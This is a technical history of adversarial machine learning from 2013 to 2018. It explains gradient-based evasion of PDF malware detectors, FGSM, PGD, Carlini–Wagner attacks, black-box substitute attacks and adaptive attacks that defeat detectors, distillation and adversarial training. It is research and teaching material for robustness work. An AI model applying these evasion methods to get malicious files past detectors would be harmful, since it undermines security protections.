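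## Gradient attacks on malware detectors and deep networks, 2013–2014

An attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights knows which features to change, because the weights are the same for every input. When the boundary is curved, the features worth changing can differ from one input to the next, and by the early 2010s some researchers thought this made such classifiers safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear SVM. They suspected that the SVM's complicated transformation made it hard to tell which features mattered. Biggio and Roli later objected that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was no evidence that attacks designed for nonlinear ones would also fail.

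The same year, Šrndić and Laskov joined Biggio and five others in a paper that overturned their earlier conclusion, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013). Its attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. At any one input, the attacker can use the gradient like a linear classifier's weights, except that it must be recomputed after each change to the input.

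### Following the slope of the score

Let g(x) be the score, positive for malicious files, and let x⁰ be the file that the attacker wants to get through. The attacker tries to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the size of the change. Barely crossing the boundary would be enough to fool the classifier, but the defender could undo that by moving the threshold slightly, so the attacker lowers the score as far as the limit allows. The procedure has four steps:

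1. Compute the gradient of g at the current input.
2. Take a small step in the opposite direction.
3. If the input is now further than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

A gradient attack works on any classifier whose score has a computable gradient. An SVM with an RBF kernel scores an input by its similarity to stored training points. This similarity falls quickly with distance, so each step of the attack moves the input away from nearby malicious points and towards nearby benign ones. For a neural network, the chain rule gives the gradient layer by layer.

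The descent can fail in regions far from all training data. Training hardly constrains the score there, so it may be flat and still positive, and the attack stops without having evaded anything. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards similarity to known benign samples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), summed over n benign samples xᵢ.

The sum estimates how densely benign data surround x, h sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets the term's weight. The term gives the attacker a direction to follow where the score is flat. It also steers the attack towards regions where an estimate of g is more reliable, which helps an attacker who doesn't have g itself. However, the path is less direct, so the attack may require more changes.

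An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's parameters estimates g by training a surrogate classifier, as in any transfer attack. Biggio and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, and can have the real classifier label the surrogate's training samples.

### Digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first attacked a linear SVM trained on 100 handwritten digits to tell 3s from 7s. They let the attack change a 3 by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, or about 6 of 255 levels per pixel on average. Without the density term, the SVM soon labelled the image a 7, though the image looked little like a 7. With the density term, the score fell more slowly and the image came to look like a mixture of the two digits.

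The more realistic test used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Each keyword marks a type of embedded object. The attack could only raise these counts, because appending objects to a PDF is easy but removing them can corrupt the file. The limit on the number of keywords added, d_max, ranged from 0 to 50. Biggio and colleagues set every detector to block 0.5% of benign files.

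The linear SVM's detection rate fell almost to zero after only 5 to 10 keyword additions. Because of the ℓ1 limit, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized", until it reached the maximum count. The RBF SVM's detection rate fell more slowly. The neural networks seemed much more robust than either, but only because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the descent stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. When Biggio and colleagues added the density term, the attack evaded the neural networks and some of the RBF SVMs far more often. The term weakened the attack on the linear SVM, where following the classifier's gradient alone was already the best approach.

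Attackers who knew the real detector's parameters succeeded only slightly more often than those who used a surrogate trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector had learned from. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov had first supposed that nonlinear PDF detectors would resist evasion, but later used the same method to evade them.

### Near-invisible changes to photographs

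The second group was studying what deep networks had learned, not security. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's output. The changes they found were almost invisible, though according to Biggio and Roli the group had expected the background or the shape of the object to change.

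For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label l, they wanted to

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to the network labelling x + r as l and every pixel staying between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised c‖r‖ plus the network's loss for the label l. A large c keeps the change r small but may not alter the label, so they searched for a value of c that gave a small change and the label l. For each c they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

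Biggio's attack lowers the classifier's score as far as possible within a fixed limit on how much the input can change. The attack in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" instead looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Both follow the gradient with respect to the input.

The method succeeded on every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. They made AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, classify images of quite different things as "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

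On MNIST digits, changes of around 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified 51% correctly.

### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues then showed the altered digits to models other than the one they had attacked. Three models were linear, with different penalties on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and one was an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reproduce its input, with a classifier on top. The table gives the error rates of the nonlinear models on each set of altered images:

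| Model attacked | Its ordinary test error | Average change | Error of 100-unit network | Error of 200-unit network | Error of autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 1.64% | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
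| 200-unit network | 1.54% | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| none (random noise) | – | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

The linear models also misclassified images altered for other models, but these errors are poor evidence of transfer because the linear models misclassified many unaltered digits too. The linear model with the strong penalty had an error rate of 21.1% on images altered for the 100-unit network and 21.2% on the original images.

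Much of the difference between rows comes from the size of the change. An attack that stops just past one model's boundary often fails to cross another's. A second experiment makes this clearer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained three networks. A and B learned from the first half, with different numbers of units, while C had A's design but learned from the second half. They tested each network on images altered for the others, first with the smallest change that worked and then with the same change enlarged to 0.1:

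| Attacked | Tested on | Training data | Error at smallest change (about 0.06) | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| none (random noise) | all three | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

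The smallest changes transferred weakly between networks with no training images in common, though they still produced two to four times the error of random noise. When the size of the change was increased to 0.1, transfer was substantial. An attacker who doesn't need the smallest possible change can therefore prepare an attack on one network and use it on another trained on data the attacker has never seen.

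### Who discovered adversarial examples

Many papers, including *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), still credit Szegedy and colleagues with the discovery. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the rival paper and so have an interest in the answer, dispute this. But they fairly describe the two findings as parallel, and say that the groups started from different premises. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, agrees that both groups found the gradient method independently in 2013. It also names earlier work, going back to Kearns and Li in 1988 and including the spam-filter attacks of 2004.

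Biggio and colleagues presented the first gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers at a conference in September 2013. Their paper also included the first transfer attack, which used a surrogate of the same type as the target but trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper that December. It introduced the term "adversarial example" and was the first to show near-invisible changes to photographs that fooled networks, and transfer between networks of different designs. It surprised people in 2013 that such small changes could fool networks that otherwise classified photographs very well.

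### One step instead of many

L-BFGS was slow, because each image needed a long search. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with one step. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, treats the loss as a linear function of the input within the perturbation set:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + v·δ,

where v is the gradient of the loss at x. Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. As in the ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, every pixel should then move by the full ε, here in the direction that raises the loss. The best change is therefore

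δ = ε · sign(v),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖v‖₁, the ℓ∞ case of the dual-norm formula. For v = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise is 0.08. FGSM solves the linearised inner maximisation exactly. For a linear model with two classes it is also the worst possible attack on the true loss, while for a deep network it is only an approximation. Its cost is a single gradient computation.

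Tiny changes across an image can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a linear score gives each number a weight of size 0.01, changing one by 0.007 moves the score by 0.00007, while changing all of them by 0.007, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. This is why a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a much smaller change in the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph.

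They measured error rates on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Softmax regression is a linear classifier for several classes, and maxout is a type of neural network.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
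| twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Averaging twelve networks did little to help, since an attack computed on just one of them still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. The RBF network, which is confident only near typical examples of a class, also made many mistakes, but with very low confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper models of this kind that both resisted attack and fitted the training data.

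FGSM is fast but crude. An ε of 0.25 changes every pixel by a quarter of the full range, which people can see, though they can still read the digits. That is about four times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool their two-layer networks.

### Rare pockets or too much linearity

The two groups explained these failures in opposite ways. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered densely through the space of possible images, which they compared to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes. Similarly, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, though one lies next to nearly every test image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they are too linear. Designers choose components that behave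 almost linearly because these are easier to train, and many small changes to the input can then add up as they do in a linear model.

Most of the early evidence counted against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the label stayed wrong over a wide, unbroken range of ε. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their changes to images, which should have carried the images out of a small pocket, but all of them still fooled the network they were made for, and many more fooled other networks than before. Their linear models were vulnerable too, although a linear model has one flat boundary and so cannot form pockets. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) added that the analogy with rational numbers does not explain why training would create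 such strange regions.

Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, a change that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digits altered to fool a maxout network. When softmax regression also misclassified a digit, its wrong label matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the less linear RBF network. By the same reasoning, one change should work on many images. In a two-class linear model, the most damaging change is identical for every input of a class, even though the attacker computes it separately for each input.

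The linear explanation also has weaknesses. Tanay and Griffin objected that adding pixels to an image increases its ordinary score as well as the attack's effect on that score. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and found that a linear SVM was no easier to fool, measured by the change per pixel. However, they filled in the new pixels by interpolation, which added no detail. Another of their examples, which is harder to answer, uses images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half is noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learns to add up the 5,000 pixels on the right, which gives 0 for black and 5,000 for white, with the boundary at 2,500. To cross it, an attacker has to move each of these pixels by 0.5, which turns the right half visibly grey. So a linear model with many inputs can be robust, depending on how ε‖w‖₁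 compares with the margin.

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary lies too close to the data because it is tilted. If the training images hardly vary in some pattern of pixels, a classifier can give that pattern a large weight with almost no effect on its accuracy. An attacker can then change the score greatly by adding a little of the pattern to an image.

Later measurements contradicted the strict form of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and the score is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding every region that a straight line passes through. Lines from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. Along these lines, the gradient differed from its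 starting value by more than 250% on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer regions. These networks were therefore more linear than ordinary ones, although the linear explanation attributes vulnerability to too much linearity. FGSM can still succeed when the loss isn't linear, because it only needs the loss to rise enough. But if the loss were linear, no attack could do better than one FGSM step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* makes the related point that the theory struggles to explain why attacks with many steps work better.

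Later research has not revived the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that they fill dense regions instead. Other researchers trace them to patterns in the data that predict the label but are easy to alter. A newer proposal attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that in small artificial settings this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, because a change aimed at one concept also disturbs others. They argue that it can also explain transfer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, could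 make toy models more or less robust by controlling the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the reverse effect and found that training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. They also write that researchers still have no consensus on the basic mechanism.

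## The first defences for deep networks and the attacks that broke them, 2014–2017

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to a network's training data, but L-BFGS was too slow to make this practical. FGSM could produce new ones at each training step. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the attacked loss,

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(v), y),

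where v is the gradient of the loss at x, and α was 0.5 in all their experiments. They recomputed the attack from the current parameters, so the network never trained on outdated adversarial examples.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. Two networks trained on digits with random changes of up to the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples.

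When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. It misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples computed on the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the examples were computed on the trained network itself. An attacker who knows a network's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so FGSM was probably no longer finding the input changes most harmful to the trained network.

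### The min–max problem with a one-step attacker

In November 2015, two groups proposed training networks on the robust objective itself, the sum of the inner maxima over the training points. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, let the attacker change each image by at most c in a chosen norm. They also showed how to differentiate a loss that contains a maximisation. If δ* is the worst change for the current parameters, then almost everywhere

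gradient of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

The trainer can therefore find the worst change, treat the changed image as an ordinary training example and update the parameters as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues had worried that training on FGSM examples ignores how the attacker will react when the parameters change, but the trainer can ignore that reaction if the change used is exactly the worst one.

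Computing the exact worst change is impractical for a deep network, so Huang and colleagues used a linear approximation of the network at each image and took a single step of the maximum allowed length, c. With an ℓ∞ limit, this step is FGSM. They mostly used an ℓ2 limit, for which the step follows the gradient rather than its sign.

They also designed a slightly stronger attack for testing. For each wrong class j, it estimates the distance to the boundary as

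(p_y − p_j) / ‖h_j − h_y‖∗,

where p_y and p_j are the probabilities of the true class and class j, and h_y and h_j are their gradients. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2 and the norm is 2, the estimated distance is 0.25. The attack then moves towards the class with the nearest boundary. The table gives accuracies under this attack, with changes of ℓ2 size 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation, in the last column, is a common technique that rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable.

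| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 97.7% | 7.4% | 41.0% | 73.8% |
| dropout (random deletion of units) | 98.2% | 19.3% | 46.6% | 68.7% |
| Goodfellow's mixed objective | 99.1% | 83.6% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| min–max with one step | 99.0% | 86.2% | 75.0% | 75.9% |

The min–max version did best under attack, but its lead over the mixed objective was small, and the MNIST networks differed in size. In the last column, ordinary training with batch normalisation came within about two points of the best defence, even though batch normalisation does nothing to prepare a network for an attacker. This suggests that a one-step attack was a poor measure of how easily those networks could be fooled.

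Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the same objective from robust optimisation, citing Xu and colleagues' theorem on support vector machines. They gave each training point its own uncertainty set, so the attacker again perturbed each point separately. They considered the inner maximisation intractable and replaced it with one gradient step before each parameter update, which roughly doubled the training time.

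Shaham and colleagues' MNIST network classified 99.09% of ordinary test digits correctly but none of the 1,203 adversarial examples made for it. After retraining under an ℓ∞ limit, it classified 79.96% of those examples and 99.33% of the ordinary digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure raised accuracy on 1,712 such examples from zero to 65.01%. But these examples were computed on the original networks, so the figures measure resistance to a transfer attack. When Shaham and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, they used FGSM, the same kind of step as in training. They mentioned projected gradient descent as an alternative way to solve the inner maximisation problem, and Mądry and colleagues built their method around it two years later.

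### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran a much larger test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, they trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on 50 machines, with adversarial images making up half of each batch. They drew ε at random for each image because a network trained with a single ε became robust only to that value.

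Their training attack took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely. They then tested the network against this attack and against two iterated ones, which take many steps of one brightness level each and never move a pixel by more than ε. One iterated attack moves away from the true class, and the other towards the least likely class. These are the accuracies at ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255:

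| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| one step towards least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| many steps away from true class | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| many steps towards least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

One-step training almost eliminated the damage from one-step attacks but gave practically no protection against iterated ones. Kurakin and colleagues also tried using iterated attacks during training, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that robustness to so many possible changes might require much larger models. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks became more robust as they grew, though none came close to withstanding iterated attacks.

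They also found that the choice of test could make a defended network look more accurate under attack than on ordinary photographs. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of ordinary photographs, but 87.0% of photographs attacked with FGSM at ε = 16. A worst-case attack can never raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave a photograph unchanged.

Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and the rule is so simple that the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns were less predictable. Label leaking had also occurred in Goodfellow's MNIST network, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to notice beside the errors that the attack caused.

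### What the other attacks minimise

FGSM uses a fixed ε, but two other attacks of the period, DeepFool and the saliency-map attack, looked for the smallest change under some measure, as L-BFGS had. DeepFool, published by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2015, minimises the ℓ2 size of a change that produces any wrong label. It treats the network as linear, computes the shortest step across the nearest boundary, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. The saliency-map attack minimises the number of changed pixels. At each step, it uses gradients to find the pair of pixels that does most to raise the chosen class's score while lowering the combined score of all other classes, and changes both. Both searches are approximate, so a smaller change than the one they find may exist.

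### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed making the gradients too small for an attacker to use. A network's last layer turns its raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is

e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is its logit. For logits of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost 0 at T = 1, but 42%, 33% and 25% at T = 20. Defensive distillation uses the temperature as follows:

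1. Train a network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels.
2. Record the probabilities that it assigns to each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues hoped the probabilities would teach the second network how classes resemble each other, for instance that a badly written 7 looks somewhat like a 1, and so keep it from becoming overconfident. They also showed that raising T, with the logits fixed, makes the probabilities respond less to changes in the input. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

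Papernot and colleagues ran the saliency-map attack on 100 images from each dataset, trying to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes by changing at most 112 input values. At temperature T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Distillation also shrank some gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

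Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that distillation shrinks the gradients by making the logits larger. To give one of two classes a probability of 99.3% at T = 100, the network needs logits 500 apart. When T returns to 1, the other class's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit arithmetic that Papernot and colleagues used rounds this to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. This gives little protection, because changing T does not move the boundary between the classes. Dividing all logits by the same number never changes which is largest.

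Carlini and Wagner therefore scaled the logits back down before computing the attack and made two other minor changes. On distilled MNIST networks, the modified saliency-map attack then succeeded for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The original attack had computed its gradients from the logits, but when Papernot and colleagues tested distillation, they computed them from the probabilities, which distillation had flattened.

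### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published three stronger attacks, one each for the number of changed pixels, the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 version looks for a small change δ that makes the network choose a target class t, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

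Zᵢ is the logit of class i. If the target's logit is 8 and the highest other logit is 12, f is 4. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum of zero when the two logits are equal, and from then on the attack only minimises the size of the change to the input. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target leads by 5.

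Because f depends on logits, it doesn't flatten out when the probabilities do. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, f with κ = 0 becomes 100 times as large, and dividing c by 100 gives the same attack. The attack searches over 20 rounds for the smallest c that still produces the target label.

Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. Instead of cutting off values outside this range, the attack writes the changed image as

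x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimises w, which can take any value. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so the image is always valid and standard optimisers can run without interruption. Finally, the attack rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels of a real image file, and repairs the result if rounding has undone the attack.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and three ways of keeping the pixels in range. The choice of f mattered far more. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, the logit version always succeeded, with an average change to the image of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. A similar function based on probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. The slope of the cross-entropy version averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so no single value of c worked for the whole search. Using a change of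 variables to keep the pixels in range altered the images about as much as simple clipping did.

All three attacks succeeded on 100% of images, for both distilled and ordinary networks. An attack without a limit on the size of the change should almost always succeed eventually, so the size of the changes matters more than the success rate. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation did not significantly increase it. On ImageNet, they could fool Inception v3 in some cases by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

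Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without attacking the distilled network directly. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with the attack's confidence parameter κ set high, and these examples transferred to the distilled network. They proposed this transfer test as a simple check that every new defence should pass.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

Other researchers left the classifier unchanged and tried to detect adversarial inputs so that the system could reject them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Some were neural networks trained to separate ordinary images from attacked ones. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the network's inner layers, or checked whether blurring the image or randomly switching off units in the network changed the label.

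Carlini and Wagner considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew its type but not its parameters, and attackers who knew both. Against a known detector, they changed the attack's loss function to penalise detection as well. When the detector was a neural network, they combined it with the classifier into a single network with "adversarial" as an extra class. Any attack that made this network choose an ordinary wrong class also evaded the detector.

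They defeated all ten detectors. Switching units off at random made evasion noticeably harder but did not prevent it. A method that measured how close an image's internal representation was to those of the training images worked relatively well on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The features that had seemed to distinguish adversarial examples were properties of particular attacks, and an attacker who knew that a detector used them could avoid them. An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

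### Attacks without the parameters

A defender might still hope that attackers would never get the parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker could manage with labels alone. They trained a substitute network as follows:

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind, such as handwritten digits.
2. Ask the target classifier to label them, and train the substitute on the answers.
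3. Use the substitute's gradients to change each input in a direction that strongly affects its output.
4. Add the changed inputs to the set, and repeat from step 2.

The attacker learns more about the target's boundary from the changed inputs than from random ones. FGSM examples from a substitute trained on 6,400 labelled inputs fooled a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind 84.24% of the time. With simpler substitutes, the rates were 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. The researchers had supplied the training digits for these services, so the experiments didn't test classifiers that protected anything of value. Substitutes also got around defences that worked by flattening gradients, since the attacker could use the substitute's gradients instead.

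How well an attack transfers depends on how it was computed. Kurakin and colleagues tested adversarial examples that fooled one Inception v3 network on another that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training images. At ε = 16, one-step FGSM examples fooled the second network 56% to 58% of the time. Examples from iterated attacks away from the true class did so 41% to 46% of the time, and those from iterated attacks towards the least likely class only 13% to 15%. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that taking many steps fits the attack too closely to one network, and that this gave defenders some indirect protection. Carlini and Wagner's iterated method weakened that argument, because its examples transferred well when its confidence parameter, κ, was large.

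### Training on other networks' attacks

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training had seemed to work so well. Such training can reach a low loss by making FGSM fail instead of making the network robust. The network can develop small, sharp bends in its loss around the training images, so that the gradient there points in a direction of little use to the attacker. A single step along that gradient then does little harm, although harmful changes of the same size still exist.

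They exposed this with an attack that first takes a small random step, to get away from the bends in the loss surface near the input, and then uses the rest of the perturbation budget ε for a gradient step. This attack was much more effective than FGSM and still computed only one gradient. Attacks transferred from undefended networks could also do more damage than one-step attacks that used the defended network's own gradient. Goodfellow's 2014 results had shown a small gap in the same direction.

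Ensemble adversarial training removes the advantage of these bends. It takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks, which are trained beforehand and kept fixed. The new network can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify the changed images correctly. On ImageNet, this made networks much more robust to transfer attacks, and one of them won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences.

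The method remained weak against white-box attackers. All its training examples came from single gradient steps, many computed on other networks, so the new network never trained against an attacker who followed its gradient for many steps. Even the gain against transfer attacks shrank when other researchers developed attacks that transferred better. In this period, researchers repeatedly tested defences with attacks designed before the defences existed, and high scores on those tests were weak evidence that a defence would withstand an attacker who took it into account.

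## Adversarial training as robust optimisation, 2017–2018

Kurakin and colleagues had found that training on attacks with many steps took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. But in June 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that networks trained on such attacks withstood them at test time, though far better on handwritten digits than on photographs. Their paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues still called the method the gold standard for training robust networks.

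In 2015, Huang's and Shaham's groups both proposed training a network on the worst allowed change to each image, but they thought the worst change was too hard to find and settled for a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues used the same objective but searched for the change with many steps, and they ran experiments to test how well the search worked.

### Projected gradient descent

They started from the min–max problem set out in the first section. In their version, the trainer chooses θ to minimise ρ(θ), the worst-case loss averaged over all the inputs the classifier might receive, of which the training set is a sample. They call this a saddle-point problem because the attacker tries to raise the loss while the trainer tries to lower it. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε.

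Projected gradient descent, PGD, replaces the single step of FGSM with many smaller ones:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For a limit of ε per pixel, this only means cutting back any pixel that has moved too far. The attack runs as follows:

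1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection, and return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly off, because the attacker tries to increase the loss. Cevher (2023), in the EPFL lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, also points out that the textbook method follows the gradient itself, while practitioners prefer its sign. Using the sign makes the step size easier to choose, since every feature moves by the same known amount. Biggio's 2013 attack had already combined gradient steps with a projection, and Kurakin's iterated attacks were close to PGD but started from the original image. PGD's random start moves the attack away from the sharp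 bends in the loss that Tramèr and colleagues had found around training images, and lets the attacker try again from another point.

Two steps on a small example show what repetition adds. Suppose that a classifier reads two features, and that changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ gives the margin

0.9 − 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 8δ₁δ₂.

The last term makes the effect of changing one feature depend on the other, which can't happen in a linear model. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.3, takes steps of 0.2, and happens to start at (0.05, −0.05).

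| Point | Change (δ₁, δ₂) | Slope of margin in δ₁ | Slope of margin in δ₂ | Margin | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original input | (0, 0) | −3 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| random start | (0.05, −0.05) | −3.4 | −0.6 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| after step 1 | (0.25, 0.15) | −1.8 | +1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| after step 2 | (0.3, −0.05) | −3.4 | +1.4 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| FGSM from the original input | (0.3, 0.3) | – | – | 0.42 | 0.51 |
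| worst allowed change | (0.3, −0.3) | – | – | −0.42 | 0.93 |

At the random start both slopes are negative, so the first step raises both features. The first feature is now high enough that raising the second would increase the margin, so the second step lowers the second feature instead. That step also raises the first feature to 0.45, and the projection cuts it back to 0.3. The label has now flipped, and two more steps would reach the worst allowed change. FGSM computes the slopes only once, at the original input, so it raises both features and doesn't change the label.

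### Many peaks of similar height

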